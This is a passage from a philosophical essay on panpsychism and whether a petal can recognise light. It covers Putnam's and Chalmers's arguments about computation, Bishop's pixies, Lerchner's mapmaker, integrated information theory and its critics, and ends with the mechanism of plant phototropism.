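So the petal implements the machine. The proof doesn't depend on anything special about petals, sunlight or this machine. The same method would match a petal at midnight to any other automaton without inputs, however many states it had.

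Building a state by joining unrelated ones with "or" may seem illegitimate. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, doesn't rely on this objection, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could exclude such combinations. Whether something has a mind is presumably an objective matter, so a vague line couldn't settle it.

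Searle said in 1990 that the molecules in his wall could be interpreted as running WordStar, an early word processor. He gave no proof, but Schweizer notes that Jack Copeland supplied one in 1996.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers argues that an object really implements a computation only if it passes through the right states on the actual occasion and would also have behaved correctly in other circumstances.

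The petal moved from s₃ to s₄ at 12:03 in the conditions that actually held. If a cloud had passed or a bee had landed, the petal might have entered a total state that belongs to none of the seven sets, and so is neither a nor b. Step 6 hides this problem by including everything that reaches the petal during the following minute. With that information, anyone can work out the petal's state in that minute, but Chalmers says that Putnam isn't entitled to it.

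A machine's rule may also cover states that the machine doesn't reach on a particular run. Suppose the rule adds that C leads to D and D leads back to C. A machine that starts in A never reaches C, but the rule for C is still part of what makes it that machine. Putnam's method gives the petal no state that counts as C, so it matches the petal to one run of the machine rather than to the machine itself.

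Chalmers therefore proposes a stricter definition. An object implements an automaton without inputs if there is a mapping f from its physical states onto all the automaton's states such that, for every rule P → Q,

if the object is in a physical state p with f(p) = P, this causes it to enter a state q with f(q) = Q.

The condition has to hold however the object enters p, including in situations that never arise. Putnam objected that claims about what would have happened rely on vague comparisons between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that he needs only a lawful connection, not a comparison of possible worlds. If masses attracted one another only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual surroundings, nobody would call that a law of gravity.

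### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument. He supposes that the object contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that reliably goes through a series of different states, whatever happens around it. The dial is a part with many possible settings, and it stays at whichever one it is put in.

[2, 1] means that the clock is at 2 and the dial is at 1. On the actual run the dial is at 1, so the object goes through [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on. These states stand for A, B, A and so on, as before. The states [1, 2], [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on stand for C, D, C and so on. If somebody had turned the dial to 2, the object would have gone through CDCD just as reliably. Every rule of the machine now has a physical counterpart, including the rules for C and D. With enough dial settings and a clock that never runs out of new states, the method works for any automaton without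 inputs.

Clocks and dials of this sort are common. Chalmers suggests that patterns of radioactive decay might provide a clock and marks on a rock could serve as a dial. A creased petal may well have both.

This doesn't worry him, because he thinks automata without inputs are far too simple to describe a mind. Their states follow one another in a fixed order, which a wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life could also do. A commuter who picks out her umbrella, by contrast, would have done something else if the rack had been empty.

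### Inputs and separate parts

Putnam made a narrower claim about automata with inputs and outputs. He accepted that an object must give the right responses, but argued that any object that does so implements every automaton that gives the same responses. If he was right, functionalism would reduce to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

The proof fails because the object's inner states might have followed the same order whatever inputs it received. Chalmers finds that adding an input memory as well mostly repairs it. This part enters a different state for every possible series of inputs, as a complete recording would. Strangely, the repair implies that a machine that answers 0 to every number, if given an input memory and a dial, also implements a machine that checks whether each number is prime and then answers 0 anyway. Similarly,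 any two people who behaved alike would have the same mental life if each carried a video camera and had a dial in their pocket.

Chalmers's solution is to require the machine's state to have separate parts, like the cells in Wolfram's automata, with each part corresponding to a different physical region of the object. The rule specifies how each part's next value depends on the current values of the parts, and the object has to follow it for every combination of values. A machine with 300 parts that can each be on or off has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a petal to implement it, 300 regions of the petal would have to be disposed to affect one another as the rule specifies for every combination. No choice of names for seven stages of a petal's afternoon would give its regions these dispositions.

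Even on Chalmers's account, every object implements a machine with a single state, and most implement some machine with two. He accepts this because which machines an object implements is an objective fact about it, and only a small fraction of objects implement any given complex machine.

Some enormous fakes also pass. Suppose each of three parts records the complete previous state of all three, plus the latest input. Someone could then map these records onto the states of any three-part machine. But the records would triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. No physical system could sustain that growth. Chalmers still thinks such a system shouldn't count even in theory, but he leaves open exactly why.

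The restriction to separate regions may also be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around their memories and one part of a program's state needn't stay in one place. But some limit on the mapping between physical states and an algorithm's states is necessary, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a stronger version of Putnam's result, in which every artificial neural network implements every algorithm, under minimal conditions, if any mapping between their states is allowed. This holds even on an account that requires the right causes and effects.

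### Bishop's pixies

The computer scientist Mark Bishop grants that a petal doesn't implement a whole program. Bishop, in *Dancing with Pixies*, argues that it doesn't have to. His argument is a reductio, which means that he assumes his opponents' view in order to derive something absurd from it:

1. Suppose that a robot has experiences purely because it runs a certain program.
2. Over any stretch of time, the robot receives one particular series of inputs and so goes through one particular series of computational states.
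3. By Putnam's method, a petal goes through the same series of computational states.
4. So the petal has the same experiences as the robot.

The same reasoning applies to every physical system that is open to outside influences, so there would be conscious "pixies" everywhere. Bishop finds this absurd and rejects the supposition in step 1.

He illustrates step 2 with a machine that Alan Turing described. A wheel turns by a third of a revolution every second unless a brake holds it, and a lamp lights up when the wheel stops in one of its three positions. The wheel's movement depends on when somebody uses the brake. But if the brake stays off, the wheel just repeats positions 1, 2, 3. A car's milometer counting from 1 to 6 can match this sequence if 1 and 4 stand for the first position, 2 and 5 for the second, and 3 and 6 for the third.

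Chalmers objects that the petal, unlike the robot, wouldn't have responded correctly to other inputs. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies by imagining a robot that looks at a red square and keeps reporting its colour. Engineers delete the unused parts of its program one at a time, until it can only run through a fixed series of states. Its behaviour never changes. If the original robot experiences red and the final version doesn't, the experience must fade or vanish as the parts are deleted. Bishop thinks it incredible that removing instructions the robot was never going to follow could affect what it feels.

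Chalmers had used a similar argument to defend functionalism, claiming that someone's experience wouldn't fade if silicon chips gradually replaced their neurons. Bishop's version exposes a real difficulty, which *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarises using Colin Klein's formulation. Whether something computes depends on what could have happened, but its consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen.

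Chalmers also objected that the clockwork robot, unlike the original, is not sensitive to its input. Bishop answers that a fault could leave the original robot's visual memory stuck on red. The robot would stop responding to the colours around it, but its program would receive the same data as when it saw red, so the robot should have the same experience, rather like a person hallucinating red.

This answer isn't convincing, because the faulty robot's program still has all its branches and would respond if the stuck memory changed. Chalmers makes a similar point about people who can't see, hear or move, whose brains would still respond if stimulated in the right place.

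The story about deleted instructions is stronger, but it ends with a clockwork robot, which is very different from a petal. In the robot, one part's state still sets another's in an orderly way, whereas only Putnam's definitions link the petal's seven stages to the program. Someone could therefore agree that unused instructions make no difference to experience and still insist that the causes actually at work do.

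The argument also gives little support to the claim that the petal recognises light. Bishop discusses Peter Fletcher's objection, which concerns an automaton that recognises certain strings of letters. Fletcher says that an object which matches the automaton's states on one occasion hasn't recognised the string, because a recogniser would have gone through different states if it had met a different string. Bishop replies that recognising a string differs from having an experience. He denies that experience requires the ability to respond to other inputs, but leaves open whether recognition does. So even if there are pixies in the petal, they might experience red without recognising it. If the petal would have entered its "red" state whatever reached it, it hasn't distinguished red things from anything else.

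### The mapping does the work

Another reply to Putnam draws on computational complexity theory, the study of how much work it takes to solve a problem. Suppose somebody wants to use a petal to sort photographs into roses and daisies. They show it a photograph, measure its total state a minute later, and look that state up in a table where each state is labelled "rose" or "daisy". But to write the table, somebody must first look at every photograph and decide what it shows, so the petal contributes nothing to the sorting.

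A phone app that identifies flowers also needs a mapping, since somebody has to know which patterns on the screen spell "rose". But that mapping is short and works for photographs that nobody has looked at yet. Unlike the petal, which sorts nothing, the phone does most of the sorting itself.

Douglas Hofstadter made a related objection in 1981. According to Bishop, Hofstadter complained that people can draw up a Putnam-style mapping only after the program has run, and concluded that the technique isn't science. Bishop replies that the robot could run the program again with the same inputs. The mapping would then exist in advance, and people who believe programs can be conscious would still say that the robot had the experience. This answers the complaint about timing, but the table would still contain the results of the first run, so the petal would contribute no more the second time.

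*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) adds that relabelling an object's states afterwards doesn't make it produce independent outputs. The molecules in a wall keep moving, but their motion doesn't produce different answers to different questions, so the wall scores close to zero on the paper's measure of intelligence.

The reply from complexity shows that a petal is useless as a computer, but it's unclear why an object's experience should depend on how much work it would take other people to describe it. The reply is much stronger against the claim that the petal recognises light. Sorting things into kinds takes work, and if the person who writes the table does all of it, the petal hasn't recognised anything.

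### Accepting the conclusion

Chalmers says that if Putnam's result were correct, people would have to choose between "an extreme form of panpsychism" and giving up the idea that the right computation is enough for a mind. A panpsychist might be tempted to accept the first option, including the conscious minds in everything that Bishop calls pixies.

But these pixies are very different from the faint experiences most panpsychists believe in. If every suitable mapping counts, and if running the right program is enough for experience, then a petal has every experience that any program could produce, including enjoying a basketball game and suffering terrible pain at the same time. It has these experiences in the dark too, and so does the flowerpot. Accepting all this therefore gives no reason to think that something special happens when light strikes a flower.

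Schweizer takes the other option. He asks readers to imagine that cognitive scientists have found the program that the human brain runs. On the simple mapping account, a bucket of water runs it too. Schweizer accepts that, but denies that the bucket has a mind, because running the program isn't enough. He points out that other sciences don't use a single abstract condition to classify what they study. Geologists, for example, don't use one to decide whether something is a tectonic plate. Psychologists want to explain abilities such as learning a language and planning ahead, and the bucket has none of them.

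On Schweizer's view, step 4 of the flower argument doesn't follow from step 3, even if step 3 is true of everything. The petal computes, but computing isn't by itself a simple kind of cognition.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

The dispute revived in March 2026, when Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind argued in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that no computer program could produce consciousness. The paper is mainly about AI, but its argument also applies to petals.

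Lerchner starts from the difference between continuous physical change and a computer's limited set of symbols. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change, but if both voltages count as "1", nothing changes in the computation. Lerchner argues that somebody has to decide that the two voltages count as the same symbol. He calls this "alphabetization" and whoever does it a "mapmaker". A mapmaker needs concepts, which on his view come from experience. He concludes that computation requires someone who is already conscious, so it can't be what produces consciousness in the first place.

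Lerchner accepts that physical systems can settle into stable states on their own, as a transistor does when it holds at 5 volts, but he denies that these states are already symbols. The same series of voltages could stand for a melody, the melody played backwards or a list of share prices, and nothing in the voltages favours one reading. He makes the same objection to Piccinini's mechanistic account, which was meant to make computation a fact about how a mechanism works. Lerchner argues that even if the mechanism has stable states, people still have to group them into an alphabet.

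Lerchner also uses photosynthesis as an example. A computer that simulates it perfectly doesn't make any sugar, because it lacks the chemistry. He thinks a simulated brain would lack experience for a similar reason, though he allows that an artificial system with the right physical make-up might be conscious.

### Labels and causes

Ma and Kanai published a direct reply, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, in June 2026. They concede that labels depend on people, since an engineer can call a high voltage either "1" or "0". But changing the label doesn't open or close a gate in the circuit, or affect what the circuit would do if somebody changed one of its voltages.

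Ma and Kanai separate the choice of labels from two other choices scientists have to make. One is deciding where a system begins and ends and which of its features to measure. The other is finding the level of detail at which its causes and effects are clearest. These choices can be wrong in a way that labels can't. If researchers divide a brain into the wrong parts, for example, they will predict effects that don't occur when they stimulate one of those parts. The melody example shows that labels are arbitrary, but not that these other choices are.

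*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) applies the same idea to Putnam's mapping, which pairs a petal's states with a machine's. But changing the petal's state doesn't generally have the effect that the corresponding change would have in the machine.

This seems the right answer to Lerchner's argument as it stands, but Ma and Kanai admit that a system doesn't choose its own boundaries. They claim only that the system's own behaviour determines the right level of detail once scientists have chosen the boundaries and possible interventions well and settled on a criterion. A panpsychist would want experience to be more independent of scientists' choices than that, since whether a bee is in pain shouldn't depend on which criterion a scientist chooses. Ma and Kanai reply that theories of consciousness make different predictions, which researchers can test.

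Ma and Kanai's requirements also count against the pigment molecule. They hold that a computational property can be a candidate for what makes something conscious only if it survives relabelling and involves several variables that constrain one another. A bimetallic strip, which bends when it gets warmer, meets the first requirement because its bending doesn't depend on labels. It fails the second because their simple description of it has only one variable. A pigment molecule described only as excited or at rest fails for the same reason. The requirements are only a minimum. Ma and Kanai discuss a small artificial network that meets both and corrects disturbances by returning to stored patterns, but they don't consider it a plausible candidate for consciousness.

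### Bishop and Nasuto's answer

In *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Bishop and Slawomir Nasuto trace Lerchner's main ideas through several decades of earlier work, including their own, and defend those ideas against people who locate computation in mechanisms.

One of their examples illustrates the same point as Müller's string of digits with a two-input electronic gate. Its output is 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes "and", because its output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is true when at least one input is.

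Ma and Kanai's distinction suggests the reply that the two readings give different names to one pattern of behaviour, which exists whatever anyone calls it. Bishop and Nasuto themselves say that fewer readings stay consistent as a system becomes more complex, though they think some choice always remains.

Bishop and Nasuto have a more general argument against the mechanistic account. If a brain and a chip perform the same computation, the two have that computation in common, so it must be an abstract type. Describing the mechanism in detail narrows the range of systems that belong to the type, but Bishop and Nasuto say a mapmaker still has to identify which ones do. They don't think evolution can do this, because natural selection favours mechanisms that help an organism, and one mechanism can fit several incompatible computational descriptions. They object to Kanai's view for the same reason,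 since "the right causal organisation" is also a type.

This argument seems to prove too much. "Living" and "metabolising" are also types, so if belonging to a type always required a mapmaker, being alive would require one too. Yet Bishop and Nasuto hold that consciousness depends on how a living body maintains itself, because this gives the body something at stake. They say that they identify each instance of consciousness with a particular physical process, not one type with another. But a defender of the mechanistic account can say the same about each instance of computing.

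Their stronger point is that two systems might share a causal organisation even though only one maintains itself and has anything to lose. This may be a good reason to doubt that computation is enough for consciousness, but not to think that computation exists only relative to an interpreter.

### If computation needs an interpreter

If Lerchner is right, though, a petal computes only if somebody interprets it as computing. Flowers opened in sunlight for over a hundred million years before anyone had the idea of computation, so on this view any recognition in them must have had some other basis. A botanist could treat the fading of a petal as a record of sunny days, but the botanist would be the one recognising them. Such an interpretation can't support the claim that a petal recognises light even when no animal or person is there to perceive the flower.

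A panpsychist might suggest that the petal, or something in it, is its own interpreter, because if its particles have experiences, perhaps they can give meaning to their own states. This assumes what the flower argument was meant to prove. Lerchner's mapmaker has to notice what many experiences have in common, form a concept and assign a symbol to it, and anything that could do this could already recognise things.

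None of this counts against the view of most panpsychists that experience is an intrinsic feature of matter, one that matter has in itself, whatever anyone says about it. Computation plays no part in the argument from the gap in physics or in the argument that experience couldn't arise from what wholly lacks it. Putnam's proof shows how easily people can attach labels to a petal's states, but if there is something it is like to be an electron, that doesn't depend on how anyone labels the electron's states.

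Bishop and Nasuto also regard consciousness as intrinsic, but they think it occurs only in systems organised in certain ways. A panpsychist could accept everything they say about computation and disagree only about where experience occurs. Rucker couldn't accept their account of computation, because his proof derives experience from computation.

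## Which things could be subjects: combination and integrated information

If light striking a flower is a form of recognition, something must do the recognising. That subject might be an electron, the pigment molecule that contains it, the petal, the whole plant, or the plant and the light together. An electron seems too simple to sort anything into kinds, while a whole plant includes roots that the light never reaches. Panpsychism doesn't settle which of these is the subject, because a panpsychist can hold that only the particles have experience.

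### Heaps, ponds and democracies

Leibniz and Whitehead both attributed experience to genuine units and treated many ordinary objects as aggregates, which have no experience of their own even if their parts do. Leibniz's examples included a flock of sheep and a heap of stones. Each sheep perceives, but the flock is one thing only because people find it convenient to count it as one. He also compared every piece of matter to a pond that is full of living fish but is not itself alive.

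Leibniz thought a plant was different because its dominant monad makes it a single living thing. A fallen petal would presumably be more like the pond. Whitehead disagreed about plants, writing in *Modes of Thought* (1938) that "a vegetable is a democracy", whereas one or more centres of experience dominate an animal. On this view, if a daisy feels the sun, many small events in it do the feeling, and no central subject combines their feelings. This is hard to reconcile with his 1927 remark that a tulip feels that its surroundings condition what it does, unless he meant the tulip's parts.

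### Twelve men and one sentence

Panpsychists who want the petal or the plant to be a subject face the combination problem. Koch's *Is Consciousness Everywhere?* quotes William James's 1890 version of it. James imagined telling each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together the men stand and however hard each thinks of his word, "nowhere will there be a consciousness of the whole sentence". Similarly, if every pigment molecule in a petal had a faint feeling, it wouldn't follow that anything felt the light on the petal.

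Chalmers divides the problem into three:

- How could many subjects add up to one more? It seems possible for all the particles in a brain to have their own experiences without there being any further subject.
- How could a few basic qualities produce so many? Physicists know of only a few kinds of particle, but people can taste mint, hear an oboe and feel embarrassed.
- Why is the structure of experience so unlike the structure of the brain? A view of a garden has shapes and depth that don't resemble an arrangement of neurons.

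William Seager, whom Tomasik quotes, answers that mental complexity presumably grows with physical complexity. A panpsychist should expect this, but it doesn't explain how the growth happens or which kind of complexity counts. The number of parts alone seems to be the wrong measure, since a sand dune has far more parts than a bee. Goff suggested in a 2012 lecture that each particle in his mind might contain his whole experience. Nothing would then need to combine, but he would also have a huge number of identical experiences at once.

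Tomasik denies that small experiences make up larger ones. He thinks consciousness is just another way of regarding what a system does, so he says a person's particles, the person and the larger systems she belongs to each have their own kind of consciousness. He also points out that the question of how experiencing parts make an experiencing whole sounds a lot like the ordinary mind-body problem.

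On Tomasik's view, the electron, the petal and the plant are all subjects, so nobody has to choose between them. But the petal together with a passing cloud is also a subject, and so is the petal together with half of the cloud. It takes very little to be a subject in this sense, and being one doesn't bring a thing any closer to recognising light.

### What Searle's objection demands

In a 2013 review of a book by Koch, John Searle objected that consciousness can't cover everything "like a thin veneer of jam". He insisted that there is a boundary between any two people's minds.

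Searle's objection doesn't rule out experience being everywhere, because experience could be everywhere and still be divided into separate subjects, as a floor is divided into tiles. He asks for a rule that determines which collections of matter are subjects and where each one ends. It should explain, for example, why two people in conversation are two subjects while the two halves of a healthy brain are one. Tomasik could reply that such borders are conventions, like those of a neighbourhood, but it doesn't seem to be a convention that your toothache hurts you and not the dentist.

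### The photodiode and the camera

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi first published in 2004, is the most exact answer to this demand. Barthelmeß and colleagues retell one of his examples. Someone sits in front of a screen that is sometimes lit and sometimes dark, and says "light" or "dark". A photodiode, an electronic component that responds to light, could do the same job by controlling a beeper. Why does the person see the light when the photodiode presumably doesn't?

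Tononi's answer begins with the number of alternatives. The photodiode has only two states, whereas seeing a lit screen rules out an enormous number of other things the person might have seen. But a camera sensor with a million photodiodes, each either on or off, also has an enormous number of states (2^1,000,000).

The other part of his answer is integration. The photodiodes in the sensor don't affect one another, so cutting the sensor into a million pieces wouldn't change how each piece responds to light. The sensor is no more unified than a box of loose photodiodes, even though it may carry a million bits of mutual information about a scene.

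### What phi compares

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), published in a journal in 2023, sets out the current version of the theory. Albantakis and colleagues start from experience and work towards physics. Experience exists, and they say that every experience also exists for whoever has it, is specific, is a unified whole, and has definite borders and a structure. As an example of unity, someone who wakes up in a white bedroom sees the wall and the bed together, not the left half of the room separately from the right. They conclude that a physical system with these features must affect itself, as a whole, in a specific way.

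Their measure of wholeness is φ, the Greek letter phi. It compares a system with the same system after a cut. Suppose the system is in state s, and that s′ is the next state that s does most to bring about. For each way of cutting the system into parts,

φ(cut) = p(s′ | s) × log₂ [p(s′ | s) / p_cut(s′ | s)]

Here p is the probability of s′ in the intact system, and p_cut is its probability when random noise replaces the signals on the severed connections. Researchers repeat the calculation for the system's most likely past state and keep the smaller result. They then use the cut that makes the least difference, after adjusting for how many connections it severs.

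If two lamps copy each other's state at every step and both are on now, both will certainly be on next. If a coin toss replaces the signal from the left lamp to the right one, the probability that both will be on falls to one half, so this cut has a φ of 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½), or 1. If each lamp copied only itself, cutting them apart would change nothing, and φ would be zero, as it is for the camera sensor.

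This rules out the plant and the light together as a subject. Sunlight affects the petal, but the petal has no comparable effect on the sun. Cutting the system in the direction from petal to sun therefore makes no difference, so φ is zero. A single photon is an even weaker candidate, since it no longer exists once a pigment molecule has absorbed it.

φ measures how unified a system is. For the amount of consciousness, Albantakis and colleagues use capital Φ, which adds up the φ of all the causes and effects that the system's parts specify, alone or in groups, and of the overlaps between them. Six units that copy one another in a ring have a Φ of only 7.65, whereas six units in a lattice with many different cross-connections reach 6,747. The ring is a single subject, but a very simple one.

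Because the calculation concerns what a system would do, a part can matter without being active. In one network of five units, Albantakis and colleagues find a Φ of 10.79 when one unit is on and slightly higher when it's off. If they fix that unit permanently off, Φ drops to 3.31, even though the unit's state hasn't changed. IIT therefore conflicts with Bishop's assumption that deleting the unused parts of a robot's program couldn't affect its experience.

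### One subject among many overlapping ones

Many overlapping systems can have a φ above zero, so IIT adds an exclusion rule. Among systems that share any parts, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, one unit alone has a φ of 0.06, all three together have 0.13, and a pair has 0.17. The pair is therefore the subject, and neither the trio nor either member of the pair has experience of its own.

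Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, use this rule to answer Searle. Two people in conversation form a system with some integration, but far less than either brain has, so there are two subjects and no third made up of both. The rule also implies that if surgeons could gradually weaken the 200 million nerve fibres that join the two halves of the brain, one mind would at some point split suddenly into two.

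Koch says that integrated information theory (IIT) has "squarely solved" the combination problem. IIT gives a rule for when a larger subject exists, but under that rule small experiences never combine into a larger one. Koch says that the neurons in the conscious part of his brain have no minds of their own. By the same rule, an electron that had experience elsewhere would lose it on entering that part of the brain. Panpsychists who want to build human experience out of the experiences of particles can't accept this.

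The exclusion rule is also less secure than the rest. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, call it a reasonable assumption but admit it isn't obvious from introspection. Someone with a headache who hears a blackbird can tell that the pain and the song belong to one experience, but not whether some smaller part of her brain has an experience she knows nothing about.

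### A petal, a face detector and a computer

Nobody has calculated φ for a petal, but IIT gives some guidance. Suppose that whether a pigment molecule is excited or at rest now, it is always at rest one time step later. Its present state makes no difference to its next one, so φ is zero. With a much shorter step, an excited molecule would often still be excited at the next step, and φ could be slightly above zero. IIT requires researchers to use whichever time step and division into parts give the highest value, so a φ of zero for one choice doesn't rule the molecule out as a subject.

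Even so, the molecule wouldn't be aware of light. Tononi and Koch accept that a photodiode connected to a one-bit memory has a tiny amount of experience, but they say it's conscious only of "this and not this". Being conscious of light or dark would take many more concepts. Koch makes a similar suggestion about a single atom.

The petal may be an aggregate of cells. Koch thinks it probably feels like something to be a bacterium, because so many proteins interact inside it. He says his liver might feel something too, but doubts that it feels much, because liver cells interact so little. Petal cells signal to one another, but if the interactions within each cell are much more tightly integrated, IIT implies that each cell is a subject and the petal is not. The same reasoning applies to the whole plant. Koch says there is intriguing but very preliminary evidence that trees communicate and learn,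 and adds that they could do both without experiencing anything.

IIT also gives light a smaller role than the claim about the flower requires. It treats everything outside a system as a fixed background and identifies an experience with the effects the system has on itself. So sunlight could change what a petal cell feels without that feeling being about sunlight. Albantakis and colleagues say that all meaning is intrinsic, and that researchers are still studying how such meanings can match features of the outside world.

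Whether IIT is a form of panpsychism depends on which things a person asks about. Tononi and Koch deny that everything is conscious, because a sand dune isn't. Barrett and colleagues argue that the theory nevertheless implies that subjects fill all of space and time. Most of these subjects would be extremely simple, and every piece of matter would belong to exactly one of them at any moment. A sand dune could still lack experience, provided that smaller things in it have some.

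A feedforward network, in which signals run only from input towards output, has a φ of zero for the same reason as the plant and the light. Tononi and Koch point out that such networks can find faces in photographs and read postcodes. If IIT is right, a system can therefore sort things into kinds without experiencing anything. A photodiode with a memory would experience something, even though it can't tell that what it detects is light.

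A device's behavior also doesn't determine what it feels. Albantakis and colleagues describe three devices that each count eight coins and then open a gate. Each device has three units and goes through the same cycle of eight overall states, but their wiring differs. One has a Φ of 21.01 and another has 3.64. The third isn't a single subject, because two of its units have no connections back to the other one.

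Digital computers aren't strictly feedforward, but *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a computer would probably break down into many parts with hardly any causal structure, whatever software it ran. Tononi and Koch expect the same of a computer that simulates a human brain in every detail, so they think it wouldn't be conscious, just as a computer that simulates a star doesn't bend the space around it. On their view, a silicon brain with the same causal structure as a living one would be conscious.

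### A revision that penalises certainty

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, changed the measure. They consider a single unit that keeps whatever state it is in. An experimenter can set it to on or off and see that its next state depends on that setting. But if nobody interferes, a unit that is on can only stay on, so they argue that it has no alternatives of its own and makes no difference to itself.

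If the unit stays in its present state with probability p, where p is at least one half, the revised formula is

φ = min{p log₂(2p), −log₂ p}

The first term measures how strongly the unit's state favours one outcome. The second measures how far the other outcome remains open.

| Chance of staying the same (p) | First term | Second term | Revised φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
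| 0.9 | 0.763 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A perfectly reliable unit used to get the highest score and now gets zero, the same as a coin toss. This is another reason to expect computers to score low, since engineers try to make every transistor as predictable as possible. It also means that, in Barrett and colleagues' picture, subjects leave no gaps only if nothing in nature is completely deterministic or completely random. Petals aren't obviously at risk of scoring zero, because light absorption is partly random. Mayner and colleagues add that larger systems can gain openness from fluctuations in their surroundings and from the many arrangements of parts that count as the same overall state.

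### Aaronson's grids

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the best-known objection to IIT in 2014, in response to an earlier version of the theory. He showed that simple arrangements of logic gates, doing nothing anyone would call intelligent, could have a higher φ than a human brain, and that adding more gates would raise φ without limit. He thought this refuted the theory, because a theory of consciousness has to get the clear cases right, and a plain array of gates is clearly not more conscious than a person.

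Tononi accepted the result but denied that it was a problem, arguing in a reply to Aaronson that a large flat grid of gates would be conscious. He advised Aaronson to stare at a blank wall, and said that an experience of empty space contains many places and relations between them, and that parts of the brain that support spatial vision are arranged like grids.

It's difficult to say who is right, because nobody can check whether a grid feels anything. But Aaronson has the stronger argument about evidence. Tononi needs independent support for IIT strong enough to outweigh a very implausible consequence, and the evidence from human brains also fits theories without this consequence.

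Barrett and colleagues defend a milder position, that a high Φ needn't mean a lot of consciousness in every sense. If all the gates in a grid are inactive, its experience never changes and consists only of empty space, without even a sense of time. They accept that it's still odd for the grid to feel anything. Their position is also hard to reconcile with the claim by Albantakis and colleagues that Φ is the quantity of consciousness.

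The 2025 revision of the theory excludes perfect grids of logic gates but doesn't show that a large, noisy grid would have little consciousness. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) notes that the revised φ can be zero in a deterministic system even when every cut would make a difference. Ideal logic gates are deterministic, but real gates are slightly unreliable, and unreliable systems can score high. Mayner and colleagues consider a set of two-state units that keeps its joint state with probability p and otherwise moves to any other joint state with equal probability. For one unit, the highest possible score is 0.427. For ten units, their formulas give a maximum of 2, reached when the set keeps its state one time in four, and the maximum keeps rising as the set grows.

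### The open letter and the brain experiment

In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected to its panpsychist commitments and said that experimenters had tested some ideas associated with the theory, not the theory as a whole. Many other scientists, including some who reject IIT, thought "pseudoscience" was the wrong word for a theory that makes predictions about brains.

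The letter followed early results from a large experiment by a group of laboratories called the Cogitate Consortium, which published the study in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of IIT and of its main rival, global workspace theory, had agreed in advance on each theory's predictions. In global workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance scanners, magnetic sensors outside the head and, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

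IIT's supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as the image was visible. The researchers found the sustained activity but not the synchronisation. The rival theory did no better. Its supporters had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image disappeared, but this was mostly absent. The frontal areas also carried little information about some features of the image, such as its orientation.

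The experiment tested predictions about which parts of a human brain are active during an experience, and none of them concerns petals or atoms. Human experience could occur at the back of the brain even if molecules feel nothing. Barrett and colleagues distinguish "strong" IIT, which identifies every experience in the universe with the quantities in the theory, from "weak" IIT, which uses related measures to explain particular findings about brains. Successful experiments on people might support only the weak version.

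IIT's most useful result comes from sending a magnetic pulse into the brain and measuring how varied the electrical response is. The response is reliably less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and doctors now use the method to assess people with brain injuries. But the method doesn't measure φ. Barrett and colleagues compare it to using a country's gross domestic product as a guide to its standard of living, which can be informative even though no formula connects the two.

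They also argue that φ isn't well defined for any real physical system. Calculating it requires the probability of a system's next state given only its present state. In most realistic descriptions of a brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, and the theory includes no method for handling this. So far, researchers have calculated φ only for small imaginary networks.

Tononi and Koch reply that scientists often test a theory where they can and then extend it to cases they can't test. They suggest starting with one's own consciousness, moving on to other people and monkeys, and only then considering photodiodes. This is reasonable, and Koch compares it to how physicists arrived at black holes. But physicists had equations that gave a definite answer for a collapsing star. IIT doesn't yet give one for a pigment molecule, so even if it succeeded completely with human brains, we still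 wouldn't know whether the molecule feels anything.

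## What perceiving requires beyond responding: petals, plants and bees

Even if integrated information theory identified everything that feels, we still wouldn't know which of those things perceive or recognise anything. Philosophers of perception usually start instead with things that respond to their surroundings, and ask what a response needs to count as perceiving.

At least five requirements have been proposed for a response to count as perception: a dedicated detector with a fitting response, an ability to sense things as distinct from oneself, a way of tracking one thing as the stimulation changes, a response to features that appear in no law of nature, and the possibility of being wrong. Three test cases are a petal pigment absorbing light, a seedling bending towards a window, and a bee finding a flower. All three begin with a molecule absorbing a photon.

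### How a seedling bends

*Perceiving Plants*, a blog post, describes how an oat seedling bends towards a lamp on one side and, if the lamp moves to the other side, eventually bends that way. The response begins with phototropin, a receptor protein that holds a small pigment molecule made from vitamin B2.

1. Blue light reaches the shoot from one side. The tissue absorbs and scatters some of it, so the far side gets less.
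2. The pigment in a phototropin absorbs a photon and bonds to the protein around it. The protein changes shape and can stay that way for a minute or so.
3. In its new shape, the protein chemically alters itself and other proteins. This happens more on the lit side.
4. The growth hormone auxin moves towards the shaded side. Biologists haven't yet worked out every link between this step and the one before.
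5. Auxin makes the cells there loosen their walls, take up water and lengthen.
6. The shaded side outgrows the lit side, so the shoot bends towards the light.

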